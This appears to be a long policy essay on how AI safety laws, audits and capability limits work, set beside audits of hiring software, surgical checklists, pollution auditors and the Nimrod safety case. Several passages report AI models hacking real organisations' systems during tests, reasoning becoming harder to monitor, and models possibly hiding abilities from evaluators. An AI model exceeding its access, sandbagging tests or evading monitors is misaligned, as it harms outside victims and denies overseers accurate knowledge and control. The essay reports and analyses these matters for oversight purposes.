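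Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan thinks companies could also manipulate the measure at almost no cost, by changing their training methods so that a model's loss looked worse without making the model any weaker.

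Finally, a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. For example, a test of whether a model can evade monitoring is less reliable if the model recognises the test and hides its ability.

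### How much a perplexity limit would miss

OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards, so a limit would probably restrict companies more now than in 2024.

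In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as those of the best models in that group (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true at the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since companies facing a limit would have more reason to improve the other stages of training.

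Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect if companies respected the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could get around it. The company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit.

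An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but subtler ones could be harder to find. Websites defeated P3P, the browser system for privacy policies, by making their practices look better than they were, whereas an AI company would want its model to look less capable than it is. Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they might struggle to say what counts as cheating. For example, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once for good technical reasons, which could also change their perplexity.

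Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one-quarter, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one-half. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. Measuring prediction per character would largely solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared set of texts.

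They are more worried that, while the limit is in force, companies would go on discovering better training methods without using them in their largest models. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could jump. They also think reinforcement learning alone might produce an AI that does research better than people, and that this AI could then build still more capable systems without crossing the limit.

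Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a number is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and that companies could improve the standard over time. The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining as a difficulty, and he and Kaplan both want to use other measurements alongside loss. The remaining dispute is over how much weight a limit should put on loss. Too much weight would narrow what counts as safety, because a company could treat a score within the limit as proof that its model was safe.

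### Tests that changed releases

Imperfect tests have still led companies to hold back products. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model only a limited release because of its hacking abilities, and Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public for similar reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). If a model breaks into well-protected systems in a test, it has the ability to do so, even if the test is unrealistic in other ways. Failure to break in is weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability, since it might succeed with better tools or more time.

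Tests have also exposed problems they were not designed to find. AISI's July test was meant to measure hacking ability. During the test, agents attacked outsiders, which a score for completed challenges would not have shown. AISI found out because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It has since improved its monitoring and the barriers around its tests, and it no longer gives models internet access by default.

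Anthropic found similar problems by reading records of old tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside company had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only after coming across more transcripts while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, although a Claude model might overlook the same things as the models it was checking.

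## What do AI safety laws and audits check, and who wrote the criteria?

At first, AI developers published safety frameworks voluntarily and could not be fined for ignoring them. California now requires the largest developers to write a framework and follow it, and the European Union expects the same of companies that sign its code of practice. Both let developers decide much of what their frameworks contain.

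### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft
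- follow that framework, review it every year, and give reasons for any material change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
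- make no materially false statement about its models' catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its framework
- not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

Most of these duties are procedural. The bans on false statements and retaliation are substantive, but neither limits what a model may do. The duty to follow the framework is only as substantive as the company makes it. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model that helps novices make biological weapons, releasing one breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company commits only to "consider" that risk, it can still release the model after considering it.

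The law defines catastrophic risk more broadly than some companies do. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets both thresholds far higher.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models that year, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. One likely reason is that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model can break into a company's computers without injuring anyone.

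Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener's later law requires developers to publish and report instead of limiting what they can release, which is the clearest case of narrowing in American AI law so far. But Californians lost no existing protection, because SB 1047 never took effect.

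### How SB 53 is working

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that SB 53 relies on AI companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies are meant to verify what the companies tell them. The law is also meant to produce evidence about AI's risks that later laws can use.

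More than a year after the law passed, the report still treated some basic choices as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. California also needed a stronger system for evaluating models and had to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents. Companies were therefore already required to disclose information while the state was still working out how to check it. SB 53 does not itself let officials test a model before its release.

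New York and Illinois have since copied California's approach. All three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What the EU's code adds

The EU's AI Act places a broader duty on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show compliance. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

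The other two chapters deal with technical documentation, which is procedural, and copyright, which includes a substantive promise not to get around paywalls when collecting training data. Under the safety chapter, a company works through these steps:

1. It writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.
2. It identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it must look for others, including threats to fundamental rights.
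3. It sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
4. It tests the model, usually with independent evaluators as well as its own staff.
5. It decides whether the risk meets its criteria. If not, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model.
7. After release it keeps watching for problems, and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

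Step 5 is a substantive rule with no counterpart in SB 53, although the company writes the criteria that trigger it.

| Duty | Type of rule | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Procedural | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and send it to the AI Office |
| Report on each new model | Procedural | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the AI Office |
| Use outside evaluators | Procedural | Only say whether it does | Usually |
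| Report serious incidents | Procedural | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a model that is too risky | Substantive | Only if the framework says so | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
| Not retaliate against staff who report dangers | Substantive | Yes | Yes |

The code also covers a harm that some companies had left out. It put manipulation on its compulsory list three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. That requirement probably led Anthropic to cover manipulation in its legal compliance document, although its main policy does not.

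### What the AI Office can demand

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations of their models and request corrective measures. Under the Act, those measures can include withdrawing a model from the market, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The regulator therefore doesn't have to accept a company's paperwork as proof, and accepting it was one of the four signs of narrowing.

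Martino Lena thinks access alone is not enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. For example, when OpenAI tested what its model Astra could do, Astra sometimes refused a dangerous request. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming Astra could have done the task. This was cautious, since counting refusals as failures might have hidden a dangerous ability, but OpenAI was judging which error to prefer, not measuring what Astra could do. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway.

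Under the proposed remedy, the AI Office would keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, and each developer would say what it decided and why. Officials could then see which companies made unusual choices without having to set the right answer themselves. This would make the criteria easier to dispute, but a company with a lax standard could report it honestly and keep it.

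The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for formal European standards, which bodies outside the companies draw up. Martino Lena writes that signing the code creates this presumption, but the Act does not extend it to the code. A company may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, though the code says that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

### The companies' frameworks came first

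The EU's code and SB 53 came in the summer and autumn of 2025, about two years after the first company frameworks, and adopted the same arrangement of thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and pointed out that it would formalise practices leading developers already followed.

Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the new disclosure duties to a working group of experts that Newsom had convened. Legislators did not simply take the rules from companies, but the experts had few examples to draw on besides the companies' own rules, because almost nobody else had written any for such systems.

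Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity predicts this order of events, in which the law took its standard from the organisations it regulates. Some of her six steps have clearly occurred. SB 53 is ambiguous, because it requires a company to describe its approach to risk but does not specify how good that approach must be. New structures such as frameworks, safety teams and outside assessors are also spreading, although it is too early to say how many are symbolic.

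There are also hints that professionals have begun to present AI safety as a risk to the firm. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That warning is standard in prospectuses, so it doesn't show that Anthropic neglects the risks to everyone else. There is little evidence yet that managers have recast safety as a business aim the way employers turned equal treatment into "diversity".

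Edelman also found that companies' own procedures change how employees raise grievances. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and protects those who go to the authorities. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards. These changes could matter in cases like one Duball cites from the *New York Times*, which reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models hacked Hugging Face.

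The final step, deference, has not happened in the form Edelman described. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have accepted a framework as proof that a model was safe. A class action over the Hugging Face hack may test whether a court will. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. If OpenAI answers that it followed its published framework, the court will have to decide how much weight to give that.

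SB 53 does contain a weaker kind of deference to companies. Judges in discrimination cases had a legal standard but accepted employers' procedures in its place. A California court applying SB 53 would have no separate safety standard against which to judge a company's framework, so it could ask only whether the company had followed its own rules. European officials are better placed because the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risk whatever their frameworks say.

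### New York City's audits of hiring software

AI safety laws are too new to have much of a record, but New York City has enforced an audit law for AI hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it.

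The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio. Suppose the software selects 50% of male applicants for interview and 35% of female applicants. The ratio for women is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the software. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure might help someone who sues under them.

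In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

Employers that published no audit may not have broken the law. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. The researchers called this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That may be because the software was fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law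 didn't apply to them.

The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department waited for complaints and received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline failed to reach the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

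The law achieved so little mainly because most employers never published an audit and the officials who should have noticed did not check. The auditing method mattered less. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it covers companies based on their computation and revenue, and only a handful of well-known developers qualify. But it still lets each company decide whether an event is serious enough to report.

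### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

Federal officials have no AI safety law to enforce, but the FTC can use its older power over unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It had opened the inquiry that summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

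If the FTC relies on deception charges, it will give AI developers the same reason to promise little that it gave websites. Two developers might release equally dangerous models without outside testing, after one promised that outsiders would test every model and the other said that it "may consider" outside tests. The FTC could accuse the first of deceiving its customers, but it would have a much weaker case against the second.

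SB 53 creates the same incentive because it also holds companies to their own words. A large developer can no longer protect itself by publishing nothing, as a website could in the 1990s, but it can still publish something vague. It can also keep an ambitious policy for the public and a more cautious one for regulators, though the FTC could still police the ambitious policy as a public statement.

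But customers, employees and investors may distrust a developer that promises very little. The rule that companies must explain material changes also makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly, though Zhu's proposal to list every weakened commitment would make it harder still.

The FTC could avoid the problem by relying on its power over unfair practices, as it did with data security in the BJ's case. A model that breaks into other companies' systems could cause substantial injury that the victims could not reasonably avoid, whatever its developer had promised. The FTC has not said publicly whether it will bring a case or which argument it would use.

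### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
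2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The sentence about hacking is substantive because it describes a result. Nearly everything else concerns the company's system of control, as did the British audits that Michael Power studied.

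The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Under their agreement, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies write the standards that the auditors may end up checking, and they can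 hire the auditors a month before they have to settle those standards. PwC's review of Facebook worked in much the same way.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a demanding outsider, or by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls and giving it a narrow task. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, and reports that state what the auditor left out.

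Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells such assessments, so stricter requirements could bring it business and keep cheaper rivals out. The accounting firm EY also has an interest, since *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) advises directors to oversee AI more actively, which EY can help them do. The criticism of the accord is still correct, because the text leaves these terms undefined.

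Independent experts have not agreed on criteria for AI audits. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they find. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive or proprietary details, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, and fears that evaluators who work alongside the staff will come to share their views.

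The government has its own process for reviewing advanced models under a June 2026 executive order, but the government kept the framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish it. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't judge whether the government checks anything the companies don't.

### The proposed industry standards body

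The leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), with testing that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

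FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, would be a stronger model for an AI body than the privacy programmes of the 1990s, which companies could leave whenever they liked. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves its rules. An AI body without those features would be closer to TRUSTe and its privacy seals.

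Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find a model's flaws but can't make a company change its behaviour. She thinks companies must also have a duty to fix what the testers find, and that without clear responsibilities the evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise".

### Yew and Judge on evaluations as a way to avoid regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that protective technologies can also shield companies from regulation. It uses law professor Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help a company avoid an existing law and those that influence future laws.

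Their example of avoidance is from 2021, when Google asked the EU to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies in AI, such as training a model on users' own devices so that the company never holds their data. These technologies protect users, but they would also have reduced what officials could check. Google then argued that using them would make it hard to show that its data met the requirements of the draft AI Act, or to give regulators direct access to the data.

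Safety evaluations, in their account, work in the second way. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to detect a dangerous model, and so to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". But when governments propose binding rules, companies call the science of testing immature. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and in 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments then work on improving the science, companies help pay for academic research on it, and the results make voluntary promises look more credible.

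A company can release a model based on safety tests and also say the tests are too immature to support a legal duty without strictly contradicting itself. Similarly, a hospital can rely on an imperfect blood test while opposing a law that would make everyone use it for ten years. But Yew and Judge are right that companies could make the immaturity argument indefinitely, because tests of an advancing technology will always be immature in some respect. If the tests are good enough to justify releasing a model, a company needs a better reason to say that they can't support a legal duty.

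Yew and Judge distinguish framing, which draws attention to some effects of a technology and away from others, from a pretext, which hides the true motive. They rely mostly on public statements and funding arrangements, which are good evidence of framing but can't establish a pretext. They do not claim that evaluations are useless.

### Why people wanted commitments they could test

A more favourable explanation for the turn to evaluations is that vague principles had bound nobody. Yew and Judge themselves cite Rodrigo Ochigame (2019), who argued that companies had promoted voluntary ethical principles to head off strict rules. If he is right, people who wanted to restrain companies had good reason to ask for something more specific.

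A capability threshold gives outsiders a claim they can dispute, because they can ask whether the company ran the test, what the result was, and whether the company then did what it had promised. OpenAI's extra safeguards for Astra are an example of such a promise taking effect. Legislators also found a threshold easier to write into law than a duty to be responsible.

Both explanations can be correct, because people with different aims supported the same policy. Researchers may have wanted testable promises as a first step towards binding law, while some executives hoped that no binding law would follow. The test of whether evaluations displaced regulation is what legislators did once evaluations existed. So far, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have turned voluntary frameworks into legal duties, which is more than Yew and Judge's argument would suggest. But the American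 laws mostly let companies keep setting their own standards.

### The evidence of intent

The best evidence that companies wanted narrower laws comes from California. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that the final law dropped provisions on safety and liability. OpenAI had publicly opposed SB 1047 the year before.

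Companies differed in how they responded to proposals for binding rules. Anthropic criticised the first version of SB 1047, but after legislators amended it, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require developers to admit outside evaluators. Either company would have had little reason to support these bills if it only wanted to keep the rules voluntary.

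Politicians also had their own reasons. Newsom could have signed SB 1047, and Trump's opposition to new AI rules doesn't depend on any theory about evaluations. As with privacy, the evidence for a campaign against particular legal duties is much stronger than the evidence for a plan to change what safety means. Nobody has published internal documents in which a company promotes testing because it expects tests to displace regulation. The OpenAI emails that the *New York Times* obtained are about hurrying the tests.

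Better evidence may come from the bills now before legislators. In California, the attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models:

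- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify safety, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make models meet standards that the government writes. It would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

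OpenAI supported an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act before the other two existed, so its support doesn't show that it preferred the least demanding of the three. The companies now have to take a position on standards they would not write themselves. If they accept outside evaluators but lobby to remove the government's standards, they will be defending their current power to decide what counts as safe.

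## When do checklists and audits make things safer?

People who propose putting outside evaluators in AI companies assume that checks can make a dangerous technology safer. Privacy audits offer little evidence of this, because an assessor approved Facebook's controls during the period when the company's executives learned that Cambridge Analytica had misused user data. But researchers have measured better results from checklists in operating theatres and audits of Indian factories.

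### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, and researchers turned them into a checklist of 19 items. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points:

- Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation, any allergies, and that the device measuring blood oxygen works.
- Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
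- Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and rural Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

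Antibiotics explain part of the improvement. Earlier studies had found that giving them at the right time cuts surgical infections by 33% to 88%. Three hospitals began giving them in the operating theatre instead of on the wards, where delays were common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%, and surgical wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%.

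But one hospital was already taking all six of the measured safety steps for 94% of its patients. That figure did not change, yet the hospital's complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork may be the reason, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because unobserved teams also knew about the study.

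### The same idea in Ontario

Hospitals around the world soon adopted surgical checklists. In Ontario, the health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used one, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals over three months before and three months after each introduced a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

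These results rule out a benefit as large as the one in 2009, but not a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths across the province every three months.

The two studies had different patients. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day cases, compared with about 10% in the 2009 study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In the 2009 study, the fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. But complications also fell significantly in the four hospitals in richer countries, one of which was in Toronto, so the mix of patients can't easily explain the whole difference between the studies' results. Urbach and colleagues also used administrative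 records, which are a less reliable way to detect complications than the trained data collectors used in the 2009 study.

The hospitals also introduced the checklist in different ways. In 2009 each hospital had a local leader and management support, and the researchers told that leader where the hospital was falling short before the checklist arrived. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the ministry did not require formal team training.

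Ontario hospitals reported their own checklist compliance, and almost all the large community hospitals put it at 99% or 100%. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers patient safety expert Lucian Leape's editorial on the Ontario study. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because teams may be more likely to skip items when a patient is already in serious trouble.

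Urbach and colleagues also suggest that the checklist may work less well than the 2009 study implied. Several Canadian doctors rejected this in a critique published by Longwoods, saying they were "troubled by the methodology and conclusions". Two of them had led the Toronto part of the 2009 study, and one had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, so they knew the subject well but also had a stake in it.

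Neither study assigned the checklist at random, so the dispute remains open. But the Ontario results show that a ministry can record almost perfect compliance without a detectable improvement in patients' survival. The share of operations with a completed checklist was a poor measure of whether surgery had become safer, especially when hospitals calculated it themselves.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

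A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence about audits. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and a factory could not keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row.

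But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

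1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

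Towards the end, the colleges visited a sample of factories that had stayed under the old system and found that its audits were badly corrupted. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, when only 19% were. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

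The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extreme readings contributed to this result, and capping them reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14.

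Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which could include cutting off a factory's electricity. The regulator kept the harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report. Without the penalties, accurate audits might have achieved much less.

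The experiment tested all four changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A fixed fee, for example, would not help much if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Some dishonesty remained under the new system, with auditors reporting 39% of factories as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

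### The Nimrod safety case

The Gujarat auditors had to measure known pollutants against limits the factories had not set. Engineers often face a harder task, because a complex machine can fail in ways nobody has listed. One response is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It leaves much more room for judgement than a checklist. Anthropic takes a similar approach when it asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe.

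On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a hot pipe, a danger that came from design decisions made between about 1969 and 1989.

The Nimrod already had a safety case. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and describes failures by all three organisations involved:

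- The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was among them. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work.
- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

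Haddon-Cave found that the safety case became a paperwork exercise because people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. He thought a burst hot-air duct in another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in the safety case, and that very few even knew it existed. He also complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process, not the substance. A former inspector had made much the same complaint about railways at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

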